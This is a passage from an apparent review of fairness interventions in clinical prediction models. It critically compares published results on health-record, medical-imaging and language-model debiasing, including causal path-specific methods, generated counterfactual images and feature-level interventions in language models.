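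For the first three diseases, a foundation model summarized each patient's history as 768 numbers. The researchers had trained this large, general-purpose network to predict the next event in a patient's record. A logistic regression then computed a score from these numbers, the patient's sex and race, and the frequency of visits. For schizophrenia, they trained a smaller network directly on 1,570 features, such as counts of diagnoses and tests in 90-day periods.

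The table shows the baseline and five interventions for each disease. "Fewest differences" means keeping the features whose averages differ least between the groups, and "greedy selection" means also taking into account how well each feature predicts. A dagger marks effects whose 95% interval includes zero. The second effect is the indirect effect for heart attack and diabetes, and the spurious effect for schizophrenia.

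| Disease and model | AUROC (95% interval) | Direct effect | Second effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart attack:** baseline | 0.812 (0.796–0.825) | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| Sex and race left out | 0.814 (0.799–0.832) | 0.058 | 0.149 |
| Resampling | 0.808 (0.793–0.825) | 0.007† | 0.107 |
| Greedy selection | 0.757 (0.738–0.777) | −0.005† | 0.074 |
| Fewest differences | 0.695 (0.674–0.716) | −0.006† | 0.027 |
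| Penalty on all effects | 0.663 (0.640–0.686) | −0.032 | 0.029 |
| **Lupus:** baseline | 0.625 (0.565–0.678) | −0.038 | |
| Sex and race left out | 0.726 (0.662–0.794) | −0.089 | |
| Resampling | 0.699 (0.638–0.759) | −0.022 | |
| Greedy selection | 0.577 (0.516–0.635) | −0.007† | |
| Fewest differences | 0.680 (0.613–0.741) | −0.009† | |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.654 (0.600–0.714) | −0.002† | |
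| **Diabetes:** baseline | 0.723 (0.706–0.739) | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Sex and race left out | 0.722 (0.705–0.737) | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Resampling | 0.743 (0.728–0.760) | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| Greedy selection | 0.682 (0.666–0.699) | −0.010† | 0.018 |
| Fewest differences | 0.641 (0.623–0.660) | 0.000† | 0.014 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.689 (0.671–0.709) | −0.011† | 0.009† |
| **Schizophrenia:** baseline | 0.759 (0.748–0.770) | 0.120 | −0.069 |
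| Sex and race left out | 0.756 (0.744–0.765) | 0.014† | −0.066 |
| Resampling | 0.732 (0.722–0.743) | 0.008† | −0.061 |
| Greedy selection | 0.758 (0.747–0.768) | −0.004† | −0.063 |
| Fewest differences | 0.698 (0.687–0.710) | 0.007† | −0.042 |
| Penalty on all effects | 0.739 (0.728–0.749) | −0.003† | −0.066 |

### Direct effects were cheaper to remove

In the heart attack model, resampling removed the estimated direct effect and barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.812 at baseline to 0.809 (0.808 in the paper's table). In the schizophrenia model, greedy selection also removed the estimated direct effect, and AUROC went from 0.759 to 0.758. Diabetes looks like an exception, because every diabetes model without a clear direct effect had an AUROC below 0.70.

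Results from the models that never receive sex or race suggest that diabetes may not be an exception. The true direct effect in these models is zero by definition, regardless of the flawed estimates in the table. Their AUROC was within 0.003 of the baseline for heart attack, diabetes and schizophrenia, and higher than the baseline for lupus. A model can recover most of the lost information from other variables, so withholding sex or race removes the direct effect but leaves much of the group difference.

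The indirect effect was harder to reduce. In the heart attack model, resampling lowered it from 0.153 to 0.107 with almost no loss of performance. Greedy selection reduced it to 0.074 but lowered the AUROC to 0.757, and keeping the features with the fewest differences reduced it to 0.027 at an AUROC of 0.695. All three effects are well above the 0.008 in the records. This agrees with the theory, since the indirect pathway runs through the clinical history the prediction depends on.

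Kashyap and colleagues describe the fall from 0.812 to 0.757 as a 6.8% drop, which is relative. The absolute drop is 0.055, so the model puts between five and six more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order. Because guessing gives 0.5, the model loses about 18% of its advantage over chance. The reported 7.3% drop for diabetes, from 0.743 to 0.689, is also relative, and the model loses 22% of its advantage.

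Causal methods didn't consistently beat simple feature selection. Resampling removed the direct effect best for heart attack, but for schizophrenia it lowered the AUROC to 0.732, while greedy selection barely lowered it. For diabetes, the penalty and greedy selection had similar AUROCs, but only the penalty made both the direct and indirect effects indistinguishable from zero. With greedy selection, the estimated indirect effect for schizophrenia rose from 0.015 to 0.040, although the intervals overlap.

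The lupus results are too imprecise to rank the methods. The best model's interval, 0.662 to 0.794, overlaps the intervals of all the others in the table except greedy selection. Lupus is so rare that even a large test set contains few cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 50,000 records would include about 50 cases.

### Poorly trained models can distort the comparison

Several interventions raised the AUROC for lupus, and resampling raised it for diabetes, even though in theory a constrained model can't beat the best unconstrained one. The most likely explanation is that the baselines were weak. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) tested six foundation models on records from the same New York hospital. They included the type of model that Kashyap and colleagues used, and their definitions of the diseases were very similar.

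| Disease | Same model type in the benchmark | Baseline of Kashyap and colleagues | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Lupus | 0.738 | 0.625 | 0.726 |
| Diabetes | 0.747 | 0.723 | 0.743 |

The best interventions roughly match the benchmark, so they may only have repaired a badly fitted baseline. This is clearest for lupus, where the baseline also received the patient's sex, which should have helped because most people with lupus are women. Pang and colleagues chose the regularization strength by cross-validation, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison is inexact because the patient samples and inputs differ.

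The penalty seems to lose more accuracy than the fairness constraint requires. In the heart attack baseline, the spurious effect was only −0.005, so penalizing it alone should have changed almost nothing. Instead, the AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.673 and the spurious effect doubled to −0.010. For diabetes, the same penalty reduced the AUROC to 0.518, barely better than guessing, although the baseline had no clear spurious effect to remove. Penalizing all the effects together gave a higher AUROC for diabetes than penalizing any one of them.

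These results suggest that the penalized training went wrong for reasons unrelated to fairness. For schizophrenia, where the baseline was also a neural network, the penalized models kept an AUROC between 0.739 and 0.755. The diabetes figure of 0.689 is therefore the result of one training run with both effects removed, and a better-trained model might do considerably better.

The same doubt applies to the two non-causal methods in the study. One penalized violations of equalized odds, and the other re-encoded the records to hide sex or race while keeping information about the disease. The second method's AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.515 for all four diseases, which is close to chance. With the equalized odds penalty, the schizophrenia model did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.431. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that such methods can't maintain reasonable performance, but a worse-than-chance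 result is better evidence that training failed, especially since Rodolfa and colleagues came close to equal opportunity with almost no loss of accuracy.

The choice of foundation model can matter as much as the choice of intervention. In the benchmark, the best model for diabetes had an AUROC of 0.809, which was 0.062 higher than that of the model type Kashyap and colleagues used. Its AUROC gap between racial groups was also smaller, at 0.043 instead of 0.113. A hospital could therefore improve both figures by switching models, before it removed any pathway.

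### Do models amplify bias?

For all four diseases, the estimated direct effect was larger in the baseline model's predictions than in the records. The increase ranged from 2.4-fold for diabetes to 24-fold for heart attack, and Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without fairness constraints introduce unfairness. The 24-fold figure is unstable because its denominator is an effect of 0.003, whose interval includes zero. A more basic problem is that the comparison is between effects on how many patients have a diagnosis and effects on how many the model flags.

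Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women have a warning sign. Patients with the sign have a 3% risk of heart attack and those without it have a 0.5% risk, regardless of sex. A model assigns these risks and flags everyone with the sign.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a heart attack | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Average predicted risk | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Flagged | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

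The model is perfectly calibrated and does not use sex, but the threshold alone makes the difference in flags between men and women 40 times the difference in heart attacks.

Kashyap and colleagues don't report how many patients their models flagged or how many had each disease, but both can be estimated. Pang and colleagues report Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a disease is rare and the model is well calibrated, the Brier score is slightly below the prevalence. Their scores imply that about 1.1% of the patients had a heart attack, 0.1% developed lupus and 1.7% developed diabetes. The results of the models that learned nothing suggest a prevalence of about 7.5% for schizophrenia.

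If we assume that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.812 gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% at the threshold that best balances the two. The heart attack model would then flag about 27% of patients, about 25 times the share who have a heart attack. The last two columns of the table show each direct effect divided by the matching rate.

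| Disease | Diagnosed | Flagged (estimate) | Direct effect ÷ diagnosed | Direct effect ÷ flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lupus | 0.1% | 41% | about −2 | −0.09 |
| Diabetes | 1.7% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Schizophrenia | 7.5% | 34% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

On this scale, the direct effect shrinks for diabetes and lupus and doesn't grow for heart attack, although rounding makes the lupus figure very rough. Only the schizophrenia model still seems to amplify the effect, but the interval for the records, 0.07 to 0.41, includes the model's value. The ratio is an imperfect correction, because in the example with the warning sign it rises from 0.4 to 0.67 even though the model is unbiased.

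A fairer test would measure the effects on the predicted risks before applying the threshold, because those risks are on the same scale as the diagnoses. The baseline scores would need recalibrating first. The heart attack baseline has a calibration figure of 0.387, compared with 0.011 for the resampled model. Kashyap and colleagues don't define this measure, but it is probably a Brier score. If so, 0.387 would mean that the raw scores are far too high.

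A large difference in flags can still matter to patients, because a hospital that tests everyone the model flags will test many more men than women. Raising the threshold may fix this, however, and the difference alone doesn't show that the model learned a bias that isn't in the records.

Health records can also mislead because of how patients enter them. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* describes an analysis of intensive care patients in which belonging to a minority raised the risk of death through the indirect pathway but lowered it through the direct one. The proposed explanation is that poorer access to primary care brings minority patients into intensive care with less severe conditions. The four cohorts here select patients in a similar way. For example, a woman enters the heart attack cohort only after a doctor has recorded ischaemic heart disease. If doctors recognize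 the disease later in women, the women in the cohort may be sicker than the men, which would distort the estimated effects.

### Signs and intervals

Several numbers in the text of Kashyap and colleagues disagree with those in their tables.

| Result | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, resampling: indirect effect | −0.111 | 0.107 |
| Lupus, resampling: direct effect | −0.030 | −0.022 |
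| Diabetes, baseline: upper end of the interval for the direct effect | 0.134 | 0.050 |
| Schizophrenia, greedy selection: upper end of the interval for the spurious effect | 0.049 | −0.049 |

The tables are more believable than the text. The text gives −0.111 with an interval of 0.095 to 0.115, which doesn't contain it. The −0.030 for lupus is the total effect in the table, and 0.134 is the upper end of an interval for schizophrenia. The text also calls the rise in the direct effect for schizophrenia, from 0.018 to 0.120, tenfold, but it is less than sevenfold. None of these slips changes which method did best.

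A more serious problem is that the sign of the indirect effect is inconsistent. Under the paper's formula, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect, but in the tables it equals their sum. If the tables are right, a positive indirect effect for diabetes means that records typical of Black patients raise the predicted risk. The paper's text gives the opposite interpretation, that the model underestimates Black patients' risk.

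The correlations between race and the predictions support the tables. In the resampled diabetes model, the total effect would be 0.061 if the two effects add and −0.021 if they subtract. Black patients received slightly higher predictions than others (a correlation of 0.023), which fits the positive total. With the penalty on all effects, the correlation became −0.016, although it is positive in the records. A developer who penalized the indirect effect to correct an underestimate could therefore have lowered Black patients' scores even further.

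The diabetes analysis measures effects only between Black and white patients, but the correlations also show a change for other patients. Pang and colleagues report that race is missing for 61.7% of patients in the hospital database and recorded as "other" for a further 14.1%. Membership in this combined group was not correlated with diabetes in the records, yet both the resampled and the penalized model gave the group higher predictions. An intervention that looks fair between two groups may therefore still leave predictions distorted for most patients.

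### Smaller effects and missed diagnoses

A smaller causal effect doesn't necessarily mean fewer misdiagnoses. In the heart attack model, resampling reduced the total effect of sex from 0.226 to 0.114, which narrows the difference between the shares of men and women flagged. The model could have flagged more women, fewer men, or both. Kashyap and colleagues don't report missed-diagnosis or false positive rates for either sex, so it is unclear whether the model flagged more of the women who went on to have a heart attack.

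For schizophrenia, false positives are the more important error, because research suggests that doctors overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. The records are a poor standard for measuring that error. In an external validation that Kashyap and colleagues cite, only 77% of the patients who met the definition of schizophrenia had the disease, even with the required three years of earlier records. If the wrong diagnoses are concentrated among Black patients, a model will lose AUROC when it correctly gives a misdiagnosed Black patient a low score.

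### Emergency admissions without a causal graph

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) reports errors by group. Its models predicted which emergency patients doctors would admit, using 160,016 visits to a hospital for adults and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston. The method adjusts the models' errors directly, without identifying which causal pathway produced them.

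The study compared two ways of defining the groups. Marginal debiasing protects each attribute separately, so it treats women as one group and Asian patients as another. Intersectional debiasing protects combinations of attributes, such as Asian men. A model can perform well on average for men and for Asian patients but still perform badly for Asian men.

The researchers ran separate experiments to improve calibration and to reduce missed admissions. For calibration, they repeatedly corrected a trained model's predictions wherever the average predicted risk in a group was wrong. For missed admissions, they trained models to lower the missed-admission rate in the worst-served group while keeping balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as high as possible. The table gives averages over the intersectional groups.

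| Measure | Baseline | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Missed admissions, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Missed admissions, children | 10.8% | – | 10.2% |

The average AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the baseline in both hospitals. Missed admissions fell modestly, by 1.7 for every 100 admitted adults, averaged across groups. The paper gives the relative reduction as 11.9% in one place and 11.3% in another; the rates are consistent with 11.9%. The average counts each group equally, so Native American men, with 0.1% of the visits, affect it as much as white women, with 31.4%.

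Some group results are based on very few patients. At the children's hospital, the missed-admission rate for non-Hispanic Native American boys fell from 13.4% to 10.3%. But doctors there admitted Native American patients of either sex only 11 times, and about half of those visits would have been in the test data.

The main results also don't include false positive rates by group, so part of the gain could come from flagging more patients. The calibration results are more convincing because a lower threshold can't produce them.

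When the researchers targeted missed admissions in intersectional groups at the children's hospital, one measure of overall performance, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.67 to 0.64. This area summarizes precision, the share of flagged patients whom doctors admitted, across all levels of sensitivity. The loss occurred mainly at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients. It would hardly affect a hospital that wanted to find most admissions, but it might affect one that reserved beds only for the most certain cases.

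Other measures are less favourable to debiasing. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, tested seven non-causal methods that adjust a finished model's predictions, using four medical and four other datasets. On average, every method lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity at a single threshold, and all but one lowered balanced accuracy. Two did not make error rates more equal. Losses were generally larger on the medical datasets, whose outcomes tend to be less balanced.

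The choice of measure could explain some of the difference between these results and those of Lett and colleagues. Several of the seven methods change only the threshold for each group, which can't affect the AUROC within a group but does affect F1. An unchanged AUROC therefore gives little information about the decisions a debiased model would make.

Because the admissions study has no causal graph, it also can't separate differences in need from differences in treatment. Doctors at the adult hospital admitted 39% of white patients and 14% of Black patients. Age, severity of illness and reasons for visiting the emergency department may explain much of this difference, but if doctors sent home Black patients who needed admission, those decisions appear as correct in the records. A model could then have equally low missed-admission rates in every group and still repeat the doctors' mistakes.

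## Results from medical images and language models

Chest X-rays and doctors' notes don't have separate columns for sex and possible mediators, as tables of health records do. Sex and race leave traces in many pixels or words, often the same ones that show the disease. Researchers have therefore generated new training images, penalized differences in a model's outputs, or altered signals inside the network. These methods often narrow the measured gaps between groups, but researchers have rarely checked whether the methods removed a particular causal pathway.

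### Why images are harder than tables

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) divides an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. In practice nobody can observe this division, because both kinds of feature share the same pixels. For example, the size of the rib cage gives some indication of a patient's sex and also changes how a collapsed lung looks.

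How easily a network can recognize the group depends on the type of image. Jones and Glocker trained networks to predict it and measured their AUROC:

| Image | Attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photograph | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin lesion | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin lesion | Age (under 60 or older) | 0.80 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Race (white or non-white) | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

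Most image classifiers do not take the patient's race as a separate input. In the standard fairness model, the whole image would then be the mediator, and race could influence the prediction only indirectly, through the image. A developer could keep or remove all of that influence, but to remove only the unfair part, they would first have to identify it in the pixels.

A network that recognizes a patient's group can apply a different rule to each group. To test the consequences, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on correct labels. Where the AUROC for recognizing the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as the group became easier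 to recognize. In retina photographs, the correct labels for men mostly made up for the wrong ones for women. In chest X-rays, the network could learn the wrong rule for women alone, so underdiagnosis in the labels is probably more dangerous for chest X-rays.

Many debiasing methods try to remove every trace of the group from the network's internal representation of the image. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test patients come from the same distribution as the training patients, this can't remove information an ordinary model would use without also losing information relevant to the diagnosis. As in the basic trade-off argument, the exception is a link between group and label that is present in the training data but absent from the test data. The approach also isn't selective, because making the representation fully independent of the group requires discarding some of the evidence of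 any disease that is more common in one group.

A more selective method requires knowing why the groups differ. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives three possible reasons for a difference between men and women in chest X-ray data. The disease may be more common in one sex, doctors may diagnose one sex later so that the disease looks more severe, or they may apply different standards when labelling the images. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) adds that a disease may be harder to detect in one group because it looks different there, which is another reason not to treat a performance gap alone as a measure of bias.

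### CIPHER and its four pathways

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, try to counter several pathways at once by adding generated images to the training data. Their causal graph has four routes from the protected attribute to the image:

| Route | Name in the paper | Example in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute → image | Population bias | Bone structure or overall brightness differs, whatever the disease |
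| Attribute → disease → image | Manifestation bias | A collapsed lung looks different in a smaller chest |
| Attribute → sampling → image | Prevalence bias | 56.7% of patients are white and fewer than 11% are Asian |
| Attribute → disease → sampling → image | Environment bias | Older patients are twice as likely to have respiratory problems such as fluid in the lungs |

The graph doesn't quite match these descriptions. In the example of the collapsed lung in a smaller chest, the attribute changes the image but not the disease. The routes through sampling are also unusual, because a hospital's choice of patients changes which X-rays enter the dataset but not the X-rays themselves. The graph also has no separate variable for a wrong label. If doctors miss pneumonia in Black patients, the generator learns from the same wrong labels as the classifier.

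The generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text description. Jia and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and trained it further on medical images paired with descriptions of the disease and the patient. They then produced images in four ways:

1. Generate a new image from a description of the disease alone.
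2. Generate a new image from a description of the disease and the patient's group.
3. Edit a real image to change the group but keep the disease.
4. Edit a real image to change the disease but keep the group.

The edits rely on null-text inversion, which runs the generation process backwards from a real X-ray to noise, then adjusts the generator's response to an empty description at every step until the forward process closely reproduces the original. Replacing a word in the X-ray's description, such as "white" with "Black", and running the forward process again produces the edited X-ray. In principle, everything that the word doesn't affect stays the same.

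Jia and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. For chest X-rays, they used 14,138 training images from the CheXpert Plus dataset and tested the classifiers on held-out patients from the same dataset and on 8,347 images from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. For skin lesions, they used the 10,480 images of MILK10K. The comparison methods included training on real images only, RandAugment (random changes such as rotation or contrast), and each of the four kinds of generated image on its own.

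The main measure was the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served groups. The gaps in this table are calculated from the absolute and relative reductions in the paper.

| Test data | Attribute | Gap, disease-only images | Gap, CIPHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | Age | 0.087 | 0.068 | 21.8% |
| CheXpert Plus | Race | 0.040 | 0.027 | 32.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age | 0.106 | 0.068 | 35.8% |
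| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 0.064 | 0.036 | 43.7% |
| MILK10K | Age | 0.118 | 0.108 | 8.5% |
| MILK10K | Sex | 0.049 | 0.026 | 46.6% |
| MILK10K | Skin tone | 0.120 | 0.046 | 61.6% |

The average reduction is 35.8%, as the paper's abstract reports. This is CIPHER's improvement over a classifier that already uses generated images of the first kind, not over an ordinary baseline model. The average AUROC rose by 0.003 on CheXpert Plus, 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.027 on MILK10K. On CheXpert Plus, editing only the disease gave a higher AUROC than the full method.

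The gain on MILK10K is hard to interpret because Jia and colleagues trained the generator on all 10,480 images, including the test images. The generated training images could therefore contain information about the test images. The X-ray results on MIMIC-CXR don't have this problem because the researchers used that dataset only for testing, and the average reduction over the four X-ray comparisons is still 33%. But the gain in accuracy there is tiny, and the researchers don't report how many training runs they used to calculate the error bars.

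Jia and colleagues write that the method blocks every path by which the attribute can bias the data. However, half of the training images are still originals, and the study doesn't measure path-specific effects in the classifier's predictions. The four ways of generating images also don't match the four causal paths one to one. A smaller gap is therefore evidence that the mixture of images helped, but it doesn't show which path became weaker.

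### What a generated image shows about a patient

When the generator changes a patient's race, it changes whatever image features were associated with the word for that race in its training data. Suppose the Black patients in the data arrived at the hospital sicker and had their X-rays taken on an older machine. A white patient's X-ray, edited to show a Black patient, might then show more severe disease and lower contrast. These changes would reflect average associations in one dataset, not what this patient's X-ray would have looked like had they been Black.

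Null-text inversion doesn't solve this problem. Comparing the generated image with the original can show that the generator reproduces it when the description stays the same, but there is no real image to compare the edited one with.

People can check edits to photographs of faces by eye. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators judged whether the person's sex had changed and whether other attributes, such as hair colour, had stayed the same. This check would be much harder for race in a chest X-ray. According to *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, chest X-ray models encode demographic information beyond human levels, so a radiologist might not see whether an edit had removed it.

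An edited image can still reveal a fault in a classifier. If changing the patient's race but not the disease changes the prediction, the classifier is responding to something in the edit. But *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that such an image may reflect the generator's model of plausible images, or artefacts of the procedure, rather than the classifier's decision rule. An unchanged prediction is even weaker evidence, because the edit may have missed the cue the classifier uses.

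Generated images can also be useful for training even if they depict the patient inaccurately. Jia and colleagues measured AUROC on real images, so an improvement in AUROC counts whether or not the edits were realistic. But a smaller gap on real patients doesn't show that the edited images were accurate counterfactuals.

### Equalizing confidence without a causal graph

In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) narrow gaps between groups without a causal graph. They use CLIP, a model that learns to match images with written descriptions. Their method, CMAC-MMD, calculates how much better each image matches the correct diagnosis than the best-matching wrong one. It then penalizes the model during training if the distribution of this margin differs between groups. The model needs the patient's age, sex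 and race only during training.

The researchers compared six groups defined by age and sex for skin lesions, and eight groups defined by age, sex and race for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They trained each model with three random seeds. The gap is the largest difference in sensitivity between any two groups.

| Test data | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, CMAC-MMD (95% interval) | Gap, baseline | Gap, CMAC-MMD |
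|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Skin lesions, external (BCN20000) | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Glaucoma (Harvard-FairVLMed) | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.70–0.74) | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Ordinary training partly caused the baseline gap. Zhang and colleagues compared eight models before and after fine-tuning on skin lesions. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of all eight, by 0.20 to 0.43, but widened the gap in seven. Simpler remedies worked almost as well as the new method. Giving more weight to some groups during training also produced an AUROC of 0.97, with a gap of 0.28.

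The gap for skin lesions depends on very few cancers:

| Group | Test images | Cancers | Missed, baseline | Missed, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 0–40 | 222 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 459 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 248 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men 0–40 | 166 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 415 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 480 | 170 | 28 | 21 |

The youngest group of men had eight cancers, so one more missed case raises their missed-diagnosis rate by 12.5 percentage points. The study required at least 100 images in each group, but this rate depends only on the patients with the disease.

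These counts also don't match the headline result. By the counts, the baseline missed 38% of cancers in the youngest women and 11% in women aged 41 to 60, a gap of 0.28 rather than the reported 0.50. With CMAC-MMD, the gap is 0.20 rather than the reported 0.26. For glaucoma, the counts imply that the gap rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, while the reported gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31. The two sets of figures may come from different runs or thresholds, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

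A more basic problem is that both models missed most glaucoma cases. The baseline missed 549 of 721, and CMAC-MMD missed 521, or 72%. Among white women up to 60, CMAC-MMD missed 34 of 37. A hospital would need a much lower threshold to use either model for screening, and the gap could be quite different at that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also greatly overstate the statistical significance of the fall in the gap from 0.50 to 0.26. They report a z-value of 16.1, which the standard formula gives if both gaps are treated as proportions of all 1,990 test images. But the uncertainty depends on groups with as few as eight cancers.

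The external test is the most relevant to a new hospital. AUROC fell by about 0.2 for both models, and the gap was again smaller with CMAC-MMD. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.02 in AUROC before the experiments. The interval for the difference ran from −0.03 to +0.01, so a loss larger than the margin remains possible, and the study doesn't establish the non-inferiority that the researchers claim. The only later publication of the method appears to be *Strategies to Ensure Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 University of Sydney thesis.

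### Benchmarks of image debiasing

Comparisons tend to be less favourable to debiasing methods when the researchers have no method of their own to promote. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image datasets, with five runs of each. They tuned the baseline as carefully as the debiasing methods, and the work took more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Most methods didn't reliably beat this baseline. The table shows some results for the two medical datasets, both of skin lesions.

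| Method | HAM10000: AUROC | HAM10000: gap by age | Fitz17k: AUROC | Fitz17k: gap by skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 0.884 | 0.041 | 0.897 | 0.029 |
| RandAugment | 0.891 | 0.050 | 0.913 | 0.025 |
| Bias Mimicking (resampling) | 0.895 | 0.030 | 0.910 | 0.023 |
| FSCL (similar features across groups) | 0.894 | 0.037 | 0.907 | 0.022 |
| GapReg (penalty on the gap) | 0.850 | 0.031 | 0.896 | 0.018 |
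| GroupDRO (focus on the worst group) | 0.877 | 0.050 | 0.907 | 0.019 |

Tan and colleagues recommend data augmentation, which adds variety to the training images, because RandAugment improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. On HAM10000, however, it widened the gap in AUROC. Bias Mimicking and FSCL did better, with a higher AUROC and a smaller gap on both of these datasets. GapReg, the method closest to the penalties on causal effects, narrowed the gap on HAM10000 but lowered AUROC by 0.034.

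The benchmark left out causal methods because most of them need a causal graph, which these datasets don't have, so it doesn't show whether path-specific debiasing works on images. But it does set a standard for methods such as CIPHER, which should beat a tuned baseline and ordinary augmentation under the same conditions.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents FairSDE, a method that trains the network to separate the groups, with a classifier for each one. It uses a group's own classifier only if that classifier does at least as well as the shared baseline on validation data. A hospital has to give the model each patient's group, so FairSDE adds a direct effect and can't be used to remove one.

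On three medical datasets, FairSDE raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.007 and slightly narrowed every gap. The researchers repeated each experiment three times. In the glaucoma experiment with the largest gain, the baseline's AUROC varied from 0.812 to 0.823 between runs, a spread larger than the gain. The promise of no harm strictly applies only to the validation patients. It carries over to new patients if they come from the same distribution, an assumption the researchers acknowledge.

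The training set-up can matter more than the choice of method. On HAM10000, FairSDE's baseline had an age gap of 0.131, which FairSDE reduced only to 0.122, while the tuned baseline in the benchmark had a gap of 0.041. The age groups and data splits may differ, so the two baselines aren't strictly comparable, but no method in either study changed the gap by as much as the difference between them.

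### Finding race and gender inside a language model

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. If some of these numbers represent the patient's race or gender, a researcher can change them without changing the text.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used a technique called activation patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. To find where the model represents gender, the researchers proceeded as follows:

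1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the activations for the last word.
2. Ask the model to invent a patient, and replace the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much the probability of "Male" rises, as a share of the largest possible rise.
4. Repeat for every layer and word.

For example, if the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5. For gender, the effect was concentrated in layer 18, at the last part of the disease's name. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations made every invented patient with multiple sclerosis male. Activations from the phrase "prostate cancer" had the same effect, and also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about occupations.

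The influence of race was more spread out than that of gender, with both early and middle layers contributing. Replacing one layer changed fewer patients than it had for gender, but replacing several neighbouring layers together worked better. An intervention at a single point is therefore less likely to remove race's influence.

The researchers then used patching to measure bias in a clinical task. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with neutral ones, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones. The difference between Black and white activations was 8.3 points, but it varied considerably across four versions of the question, with a reported spread of 5.8 points. The experiment resembles an estimate of a direct effect, since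 the note stays the same and only the represented gender or race changes. The researchers didn't test whether removing that effect would improve diagnoses.

### Switching features off

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to two versions of the Gemma 2 model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable concept.

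To find features related to race, the researchers ran hospital discharge summaries through the model and recorded the highest value of each feature in each summary. They used these values in a logistic regression to predict whether the patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature responded to words such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Increasing this feature raised the share of patients whom the model rated as likely to become belligerent, by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

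Switching a feature off means setting it to zero and rebuilding the activations without it. This worked fairly well when the model only had to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Before | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
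| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

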